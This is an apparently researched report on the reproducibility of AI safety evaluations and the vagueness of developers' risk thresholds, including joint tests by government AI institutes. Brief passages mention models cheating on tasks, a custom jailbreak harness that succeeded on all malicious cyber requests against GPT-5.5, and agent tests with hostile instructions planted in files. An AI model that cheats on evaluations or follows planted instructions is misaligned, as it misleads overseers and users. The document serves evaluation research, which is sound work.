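Researchers knew by 2024 that small changes to a prompt could substantially change a model's output. More recent models still have this weakness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers found that AI agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service that timed out, yet could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The comment gives no figure for this effect. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, which could change the score.

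How a tester reaches the model can also matter. Evaluators mostly use a programming interface (API), while most of the public uses a website or an app. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant both ways with 401 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a broader safety test. They asked each question three times through the ChatGPT website and three times through the API, both with and without web search.

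| Test | Website, no search | API, no search | Website, with search | API, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 79.1% | 81.9% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| SafetyBench | 85.9% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 80.6% |

Without search, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both tests, although the difference on BBQ could be due to chance. Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by up to 8 points. With search, the website was more accurate than the API on SafetyBench, which is another case where the effect of one setting depends on another.

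Individual answers varied more than the average scores. On BBQ without search, two runs through the API gave different answers to 8.9 percent of questions, and two runs through the website differed on 10 percent. An API run and a website run differed on 13 percent. In ISO 5725 terms, most of this disagreement is a lack of repeatability, and changing the access route adds a little more. The average scores differed by only 2.8 points because many of the differences cancelled out.

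This variation matters most when a requirement concerns individual requests. Encarnación and colleagues recorded six refusals across four questions, and no question was refused in all three runs under the same conditions. The numbers are tiny, but they illustrate why a single refusal isn't good evidence that a safeguard works, since a user can ask again.

The Princeton researchers recommend running every task several times, and used five runs themselves. They also found that between early 2024 and late 2025, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, so repeated runs are still needed. Many safety tests still don't report how uncertain their results are. Yu and colleagues found that 79 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on a simple proportion of passes or failures, typically without a confidence interval.

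### A tolerance band for computing resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the tasks at six resource levels with the same model and harness. At the strictest level, the system stopped a program as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and at the most generous level there was no limit.

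The success rate was 6 points higher with no memory limit than with the strictest one. Between the recommended amount of memory and three times that amount, technical failures fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but the success rate changed by less than 2 points, which is within the range of chance. The extra memory mostly prevented technical failures in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the recommended amount, the success rate rose by almost 4 points, while technical failures fell by only 1.6 points. The model was solving tasks in ways that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages.

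Anthropic therefore suggests guaranteeing each task the recommended amount of memory and stopping it only at a higher limit, with the two close enough that scores don't differ noticeably between them. This tolerance band is a good approach and works better than a single exact value, which could let a brief spike in memory use end an attempt that was going well. The right width depends on the test. On SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points.

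However, a difference small enough to be due to chance can still be real, and a developer that wants a low score can always choose the strict end of the band. The effect is small here, but such choices can add up, as they did in the car tests.

### Which settings to fix

The table ranks the settings by how much they changed a result. The ranking is rough because the studies used different tasks and models, and because a setting looks more important when researchers vary it more widely. The last four rows use other units or have no figure.

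| Setting | Comparison | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Astra on ARC-AGI-3, at the same reasoning effort | 36 to 81 points |
| Number of attempts | Llama 2, one response or the best of 50 | About 52 points, possibly in part from other changes |
| Reasoning effort | Astra on ARC-AGI-3, from none to max | Up to 45 points with one harness, 3 with the other |
| Grader errors | Calculated example with two equally harmful models | 14 points |
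| Web search | GPT-5.3 Instant on two safety tests | 2 to 8 points |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0, strict limit or none | 6 points |
| Access route | GPT-5.3 Instant, website or API | 2 to 4 points |
| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | From 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| Token budget | Simulated network attacks, 10 million or 100 million tokens | Up to 59 percent |
| Repeated runs | GPT-5.3 Instant, three runs of each question | Inconsistent answers to 6 to 21 percent of questions |
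| Prompt wording | 14 models acting as agents | No figure |

The protocol needs exact rules for how to treat cheating, how many attempts to run and how to combine their results, because these choices can change a verdict completely and writing them down takes almost no effort. It should also specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the tools (including web search) and the feedback that the model receives. It should name the grader's exact version and instructions, and require a check of the grader's errors on each model it grades.

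McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of token budgets instead of a single score. A requirement with a limit must still specify which budget's score counts. It could set a minimum budget, require a larger one if the score is still rising at that point, and cap the budget so that testing doesn't go on indefinitely.

Computing resources can vary within a tested range. Prompt wording can vary too, if the developer uses several wordings from a common set and the rule specifies whether the average or the highest score counts. The highest score makes more sense for a dangerous capability, since an attacker will keep rephrasing the prompt.

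Some details, such as the date, the hosting company and the cost, only need to be reported. Anthropic has noticed that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but hasn't measured this formally. The access route, such as a website or an API, could also just be reported when the result is far from the limit. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 2.8 points, similar to the difference between the website and the API. But if the requirement is about what the public can get from a product, the tester should use the product.

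### Fixed and best-effort scores

Prescribing a harness may favor some models over others. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them under conditions that ChatGPT users never encounter. ARC Prize chose a simple common harness because it makes comparisons between companies fairer, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it.

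OpenAI's playbook partly resolves the disagreement by matching the harness to the claim. To show that one model is better than another, evaluators should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant and use a common harness, or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. To show the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. OpenAI treats tests of safeguards similarly. In one test, AISI's experts built a custom harness that applied their jailbreak throughout long conversations with GPT-5.5, and the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

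ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its harnesses. A safety requirement could likewise include both a fixed-harness score and a best-effort score, but it must also state how each affects the verdict. Suppose a dangerous-capability test gave the same scores as ARC-AGI-3 did for Astra, and the limit was 80 percent. Under a rule that used only the Standard harness, the model would pass every time, even though an attacker with a better harness could get a nearly perfect score. A rule that used only best-effort scores would be less reproducible, because Developer A might find a better harness than Developer B.

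Developers may also try less hard to raise a model's score in a safety test. OpenAI investigated its low ARC-AGI-3 score because the result made its model look weak. If a low score had meant passing, OpenAI would have had little reason to look for settings that tripled the score.

The requirement could therefore fail a model if either score exceeds the limit. The fixed score would be a reproducible minimum that no developer could lower by making a poor effort. For the best-effort score, the rule could require at least the harness that the developer uses in its own products. OpenAI already asks evaluators of its models to include a baseline run with Codex, its coding agent. An alternative is to test every model with several named harnesses and count the highest score. This would be easier to reproduce than an open-ended search, but it would cost more, and the committee would have to update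 the list as developers invented new ways to manage long tasks.

### Faulty test items

Keeping every setting the same doesn't help if the test itself contains errors. The Princeton researchers found that grading mistakes in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, penalized agents that had solved a task correctly. The mistakes particularly affected the measure of whether agents know when they are likely to fail, because an agent that was right and confident looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents did better on this measure.

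Safety tests can also include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of prompts that its creators had designed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, there was only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

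A few harmless prompts in a test can easily change a verdict if the grader counts answers to them as violations. Suppose 20 of a test's 200 prompts are harmless and every model answers them. A model that gives harmful answers to 4 percent of the other 180 prompts will get a measured violation rate of about 13.6 percent. Every developer will then fail it under a 5 percent limit, although it should pass.

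Before a test becomes binding, people who didn't write it should check its items and answer key, and try to solve a sample of the tasks themselves. Developers should also keep full transcripts of their tests so that, if someone later finds a mistake in the answer key, the committee can regrade the old answers without rerunning the models.

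## Joint tests in which several institutes measured the same model

A committee can test only the settings it has thought of. Two teams may also differ in ways neither has noticed, such as how their software reads a model's answers, and these differences show up only when both teams test the same model. Government institutes have run several such joint tests since 2024. These are the closest thing AI has to an interlaboratory study, although the institutes rarely set out to measure how much their results differ.

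### The pilot of November 2024

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on behalf of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. (The network has since changed its name, as UK AISI (2026) explains, and under the new one it published the 2026 guidance on evaluation protocols.)

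All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The table gives the scores that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published and the standard deviation calculated from them. SQuAD2.0 uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps the correct one.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation |
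|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 points |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 points |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 points |

For GSM8K, the US and Singapore institutes gave the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After they aligned these details, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the US score. The largest difference to expect between two institutes, calculated as 2.8 times the standard deviation under the rule for precision statements, fell from about 9 points to about 2.

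The smaller figure depends on weekly meetings and joint debugging, which ordinary compliance testing doesn't include. Singapore's team could tell that something might be wrong because two other institutes had scored higher, a warning that a developer working alone would not have had. The first standard deviation, 3.4 points, is therefore probably a better guide to how much separate developers' results would vary under a similar protocol.

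For SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately left the prompting open. Singapore gave the model four examples and basic instructions, and the UK gave it basic instructions alone. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The model scored 82.7 ± 0.3 in the US test, 9.4 points above its 73.3 ± 0.4 in the UK test. The standard deviation between institutes was more than ten times the error that either reported. Anyone who took the UK's result at face value would have thought the US score impossible for the same model. If SQuAD2.0 had measured a dangerous capability and the limit had been 80, only the US institute would have failed the model, because only it had tried hard to improve the score.

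Three institutes are too few to measure a spread well. If the differences between institutes follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three results runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. For GSM8K after debugging, the interval is 0.5 to 5.5 points. With eight institutes, it would run from about two-thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate.

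The institutes also acknowledged that models had probably saturated both tests, meaning that scores were close to the maximum. This leaves little room for laboratories' results to differ. Even after the debugging, the UK institute marked 5.2 percent of the model's GSM8K answers wrong and the US institute 3.6 percent, a gap of 1.6 points in which the UK institute counted 44 percent more errors. On a harder test, a comparable difference in procedure could change the score by much more.

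### Exercises in which one institute ran the model

Later exercises involved more countries, but usually one institute ran the model and the others graded its answers. This saves effort, and the scores show how much graders differ, but they provide little information about differences between laboratories.

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from English to Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and each participating country then had people review the answers in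 languages they knew. Reviewers found errors in the automatic grades, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers working in the same language also disagreed about how to apply the grading criteria, despite detailed guides and long discussions.

Australia and Japan reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results. This part of the exercise was the most like an interlaboratory study, but the Paris summary doesn't report how much the results changed.

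For the cyber tests in the same exercise, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark. Because of what they had learned from the pilot, the participants agreed beforehand on the prompts, software and settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 100 messages. They found that this saved much of the time they would otherwise have spent reconciling results.

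The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published its results in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore ran two agents, a larger closed model (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B), on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hostile instruction. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to mishandle, for example because two possible recipients had the same name.

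Model A passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14 and 35 percent. In the second exercise, the highest pass rates were around 99 percent. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed, but both agents clearly had more trouble than the earlier models had in conversation.

A single pass rate is also hard to interpret, as the French team pointed out. An agent passes a harmful task by refusing it, but it usually passes a harmless one by completing it or asking a sensible question. Model B often couldn't operate its tools, so it failed harmless tasks for reasons that had little to do with safety. Two developers could therefore report the same pass rate, one for a reckless agent and the other for a merely incompetent one. Setting separate limits for harmful and harmless tasks would make the requirement more informative.

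The Korean team compared how the agents handled the same tasks in English and Korean. In 239 pairs of results, the agents passed both versions 62 times and failed both 118 times. They passed only the English version 50 times and only the Korean version nine times. The results match in 75 percent of pairs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.49. Singapore ran each task only once, so some of the mismatches must be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large advantage for English. A protocol for models that the public uses in several languages should therefore specify which languages to test.

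### Human and AI graders

Two AI models also graded the agents in the third exercise, and people graded the same records. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. The AI graders were more lenient in most languages. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user for details. The human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI graders counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

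The disagreements were larger for particular kinds of task. Japan's team compared its own grades for the English tasks with those of an AI grader:

| Kind of task (information leaks, in English) | Agent | Pass rate, human graders | Pass rate, AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, hostile instruction in a file or web page | Model A | 84% | 28% |
| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | Model A | 68% | 68% |
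| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | Model B | 28% | 72% |
| Harmful request | Model A | 31% | 45% |

Each kind of task had only 25 to 29 examples, but differences of 44 and 56 points are too large to blame on the small sample. The AI grader was much too strict about one kind of task and too lenient about others, so its errors partly cancel in an overall pass rate. A developer that checked its grader only against the overall pass rate from human graders could miss these errors, so the check has to cover each kind of task separately.

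Human graders aren't a perfect reference either. Seah and colleagues note that annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same record showed harm, and that some were quick to mark difficult cases as impossible to assess while others forced a verdict. Most of the English pass rates in the Japanese and Australian appendices are within a few points of each other, but for Model B on harmless requests, Japan gives 28 percent and Australia 12 percent, a difference of four tasks out of 25. Australia attributes its low figure mainly to failed tool calls and gives four examples. The two teams may have treated those failures differently, though the report doesn't present the figures as a comparison between annotators, and Japan's labels for the models may not match Australia's.

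The participants could have agreed on a verdict for each ambiguous task before grading began. For example, they could have decided whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such verdicts in future. For a legal requirement, this would be as important as fixing the decision rule in advance.

### Cyber tests at three institutes

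In the third exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran cyber tests. They tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. The institutes first ran a common baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Each then varied some of the settings.

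The choice of benchmark mattered most. In the baseline runs, Model E solved about 68 percent of the InterCode tasks but about 11 percent of the Cybench tasks. With a limit of 50 percent, the benchmark alone would determine whether Model E passed.

Most of the other settings had little effect. Removing one of the tools or changing the instructions didn't significantly change the overall success rate. Agents without the Python tool, for example, often started Python from the command line. Doubling the token budget to 5 million hardly helped, although Model E had used up its budget in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts. It mostly used the extra tokens to repeat plans that had already failed. Later models made much better use of large budgets in the UK institute's own study of simulated network attacks, so the 2025 result would be a poor basis for a permanent token limit.

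Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on InterCode by about 39 percent but hardly changed Model F's. The report's concluding recommendations and the UK institute's summary name the models the other way round. Model F's score probably changed little because the model had additional settings that prevented it from choosing very improbable words. A protocol that fixed the temperature but not the related sampling settings would therefore test these two models under different conditions. In the fraud and leakage tests, the Korean institute tried eleven temperatures with Model A and found no significant differences.

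The institutes also found that the uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. But Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49 percent of the InterCode tasks, and Model F did so on 57 percent. For those tasks, the verdict depends on whether the rule requires one success or several.

Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models' lack of skill. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file that didn't exist, which directly caused four of ten failed attempts in the example the institutes examined. A keyword search found signs of problems with files, services or the test environment in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. Better models might have found a way around many of these problems.

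These tests could have produced a reproducibility standard deviation for a skill that regulators worry about. The institutes combined their results in a statistical model that accounted for differences between tasks and benchmarks and for the effects of tokens, tools, instructions and temperature. But their preferred version has no term for the institute that ran the test, so it does not estimate the between-laboratory variance.

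### Two institutes with separate software

Singapore and Korea came closer to testing reproducibility when they examined whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office work. They used the same tasks, agents, AI grader and grading criteria, but each institute built its own software to run the test. In one task, an agent has to send another company a meeting summary without revealing an internal note about suing that company.

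Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the first round, in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes each ran 11 tasks ten times with each of three models. Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed widely. In Singapore's tests, the best model completed 39.4 percent of its runs correctly and without mishandling data, compared with 8.2 percent in Korea's. The institutes attribute such differences to the set-up and the agents' harnesses. The AI grader is an unlikely cause, because it disagreed with human reviewers about equally often at both institutes, on 18 percent of the safety grades and 6 or 7 percent of the others.

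In this round, the weakest model met 63.5 percent of the applicable safety criteria in Singapore and 59.6 percent in Korea, but this similarity is misleading. In Korea, the model usually failed before it reached any sensitive data, so 82 percent of the safety criteria never applied, compared with 26 percent in Singapore. The Korean score therefore rests on only 47 checks. A developer could get a good safety score by using a harness that prevents the agent from reaching sensitive data.

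The institutes then refined the test and repeated it with 12 tasks and a different set of models. Each institute wrote six of the tasks, and both ran all 12. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of runs that met every safety criterion ("fully safe") and the share that met every criterion ("fully correct and safe").

| Tasks written by | Model | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs | Fully correct and safe, Singapore's runs | Fully correct and safe, Korea's runs |
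|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 46.4% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 60.0% | 52.9% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 36.5% | 38.0% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that the scores still varied despite efforts to align the two environments, which shows how difficult reproducibility is. Their safety results look more reproducible than this conclusion implies. With two laboratories, the standard deviation for each model is the difference between their scores divided by √2, and the root mean square across models gives a single figure. For fully safe runs, this figure was about 14 points in the first round and about 4 in the second. With 60 runs and a true rate of 50 percent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation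 of about 6.5 points, or somewhat less because the runs repeat the same six tasks. Chance could therefore explain the second-round differences in safety.

The improvement may not be entirely due to the better protocol. The second round left out the small model that had often failed in the first, and stronger agents may be less sensitive to the details of a harness. To separate the effect of the protocol from that of the models, the institutes would have to run the new models on the old version of the test.

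The largest remaining difference is in Model B's results on Singapore's tasks. Both institutes found the model almost perfectly safe, but it completed 58.3 percent of the runs correctly in Singapore and 35.0 percent in Korea. This gap is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce. If a rule required at least 90 percent of runs on these tasks to be fully safe, Model B would pass at both institutes and the other two models would fail. If the rule instead required half of the runs to be both correct and safe, Model B would pass only in Singapore.

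Some of the other differences come from the limit on how long an agent could run, which a protocol could specify in one sentence. Singapore's software stopped an agent after 60 steps, while Korea's stopped it after 150 messages, and one step can involve several messages. On the Korean tasks, Singapore's limit stopped 17 runs and Korea's stopped none. The institutes left stopped runs out of their calculations. Model C completed 65.4 percent of the remaining runs correctly in Singapore and 50.0 percent in Korea. If Singapore had counted the stopped runs as failures, its figure would have been 56.7 percent, and the gap would have shrunk from 15 points to 7.

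Both institutes had an AI model play the user, but in Korea the agent had to decide when to consult the user, while Singapore's software automatically alternated between the agent and the simulated user. The simulated user sometimes invented approvals or booking details, which could change what the agent did next. A protocol for testing agents therefore needs to specify the simulated user as carefully as the grader, including what information it has and when it takes a turn.

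### Tests between companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, and published their findings in August. Each company applied its own internal safety tests and relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could test them. This let each company compare several models under its own conditions. But the companies chose different tests, prompts and graders, so a difference between their findings could come from any of these.

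The institutes' exercises can't fill this gap, because a government institute has little to gain from a low or a high score.

Two companies could measure how much their interests affect the results by each running the same written protocol on both companies' models. Suppose that in a test of hacking skill, Developer A scores its own model at 30 percent and B's at 42, while Developer B scores its own at 31 and A's at 41. If one company had a better harness, it would tend to get higher scores for both models. Here, each company scores its own model 11 points lower than the other company does, which suggests that each tries harder to draw out the capabilities of its competitor's model than those of its own. They would need to repeat the tests to rule out chance.

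## How developers word and apply their own thresholds

Companies rarely agree with each other on a test before they run it. Each sets its own thresholds in its safety framework, chooses its own tests and decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Without a common protocol, only the wording of their thresholds can lead two companies to the same verdict.

### Three companies' cyber thresholds

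Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

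Google DeepMind has a single level for cyber attacks, which a model reaches if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with the model's help. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, keeps this wording and explains that "additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI.

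Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 mentioned sophisticated destructive attacks but left the exact threshold open, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. The thresholds in version 3.4, from July, concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still evaluates its models' cyber skills, but its policy doesn't commit the company to adding safeguards at any particular result.

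The table lists the vaguest terms in the other two companies' thresholds, with a measurement or choice that would make each one definite.

| Threshold | Term | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "removes existing bottlenecks" | The cost and time of a completed attack, with and without the model |
| OpenAI High | "reasonably hardened" | The share of attacks that succeed on a named set of practice networks with listed defenses |
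| OpenAI High | "operationally relevant" | The share of the flaws it finds that experienced attackers, who don't know their source, would use |
| OpenAI Critical | "many" critical systems | A count of successes on a fixed list of systems, within a fixed token budget |
| Google DeepMind | "high impact" | A list of targets, or a minimum amount of damage per attack |
| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift" | The difference in success between attackers with and without the model, converted into added harm |
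| Google DeepMind | "severe scale" | A number of deaths or a sum of money per year |

Researchers could supply the procedures that most of these terms lack. But "severe scale" lacks a limit, and someone has to choose one because no experiment can determine how much harm is too much. That choice also affects "sufficient uplift", since Google DeepMind would count uplift as sufficient once it adds severe harm.

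Developers produce exact scores on cybersecurity tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. Neither score translates directly into a risk level, because OpenAI defines High by what a model could do to real targets. Someone still has to judge whether a model that scores 76 percent could also attack a reasonably well-defended company.

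### How one model could get different verdicts

Anterola and colleagues conclude that one model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on capability and Google DeepMind's on harm. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 small companies a year, causing an average of $100,000 in damage per break-in, and a new model triples the number of break-ins by automating the whole attack. If those companies' networks count as reasonably hardened, the model meets OpenAI's High threshold. The added harm is $200 million a year, so the model would stay below Google DeepMind's threshold if the company took "severe" harm to mean $1 billion a year.

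A model could also exceed Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's. Suppose that skilled criminal groups carry out 5,000 ransomware attacks a year, each causing $500,000 in harm, and that a model helps them carry out 7,500 without automating any attack from start to finish. The added harm of $1.25 billion would exceed Google DeepMind's assumed limit. Whether the model meets OpenAI's High threshold depends on how one reads the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the threshold as vague and as requiring automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. But OpenAI introduces automation with the word "including", so a reader could also treat automation as only one way to remove a bottleneck.

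Developers also measure a model's added risk against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares its model with having no generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons appears to use a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Those models could already explain a good deal of biology, so a new model's advantage over them may be smaller than its advantage over the tools of 2021.

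Two companies with identical wording could still treat equivalent models differently if they released them at different times. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider which similar models are already public and how well their makers protect them. If another company has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google DeepMind's own model probably adds little risk. This is a sensible way to judge the harm from one release, but it means that Developer A might have to add safeguards in March, while Developer B could release an equivalent model in June without them because A's safeguards had turned out to be weak.

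### Reviews of twelve companies' policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in twelve companies' policies and quotes the relevant passages, without scoring the policies. Nine policies have capability thresholds, and all twelve describe safeguards for deployment. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so two companies with similar thresholds might put very different effort into finding out whether a model has crossed them.

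Most developers define their thresholds in words. METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds allow flexibility across models and contexts while the understanding of risk is still developing. That is reasonable for one company's internal decisions. But Microsoft distinguishes medium from high biological risk partly by whether a model gives an expert "some assistance" or "a meaningful uplift", and another company's assessors could easily draw that line elsewhere.

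*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic had the highest total, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

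The study assesses thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation. To score well, a company must state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and derive measurable indicators from it. One indicator tracks the model's capability and another tracks how well the safeguards work, so that reaching a given capability score requires a given safeguard score. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The median for the whole heading was 17 percent, and even the companies' combined best practices reached only 39 percent, the lowest such figure among the study's four headings. No company yet has a precise threshold system that the others could copy, as they can with better governance.

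The ratings are limited evidence of reproducibility. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, that scoring required subjective judgement, and that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company could also raise its score by publishing a number that no other company uses. Companies with precise but different thresholds would still reach different verdicts, although outsiders could see why.

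### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tied dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to introduce the next level's safeguards. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy defined a catastrophe through examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treated the policy as a measuring instrument and asked whether different evaluators would assign a model to the same level. She objected that the higher levels were open-ended and that Anthropic hadn't rigorously justified its numbers.

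When it replaced this system in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

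Better wording would have solved only part of this problem. Anthropic's old biological threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use biological weapons. Anthropic could have defined "significantly" as doubling the share of novices who complete a laboratory task. Testing for that would still have required a slow trial, and the confidence interval might well have included both no effect and a doubling.

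Anthropic decided these cases by adding the safeguards whenever it was unsure. It complained that deciding under such uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. A company can use precaution to settle its own decisions, but a competitor that reads the same evidence less cautiously has no reason to accept the result.

Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to measurement. It described the political climate as hostile to regulation and said the safeguards for its highest levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It believed that defining those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy would go against the purpose of the policy. The new version instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the higher thresholds, it recommends that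 a developer make "a strong argument" that its model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, and that third parties decide whether the argument is good enough.

Anterola and colleagues criticize the new version for dropping the cyber category without resolving the question the old one left open. Stelling and colleagues, writing before the rewrite, warned that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation. Anthropic's published explanation partly addresses that concern. Stelling and colleagues also accept that it may be pragmatic to leave companies discretion while the technical questions are unsettled, and a threshold that everyone knows is vague may do less harm than an exact one based on a poor test.

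The rewrite, however, makes agreement between developers harder. Anthropic admits that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Third-party judges could reduce the disagreement, but only if the same judges assess every developer or all judges use the same written criteria. Uncertainty about the biological tests was also a reason to write down a decision rule for unclear results, since such a rule is most useful when most results are unclear.

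### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

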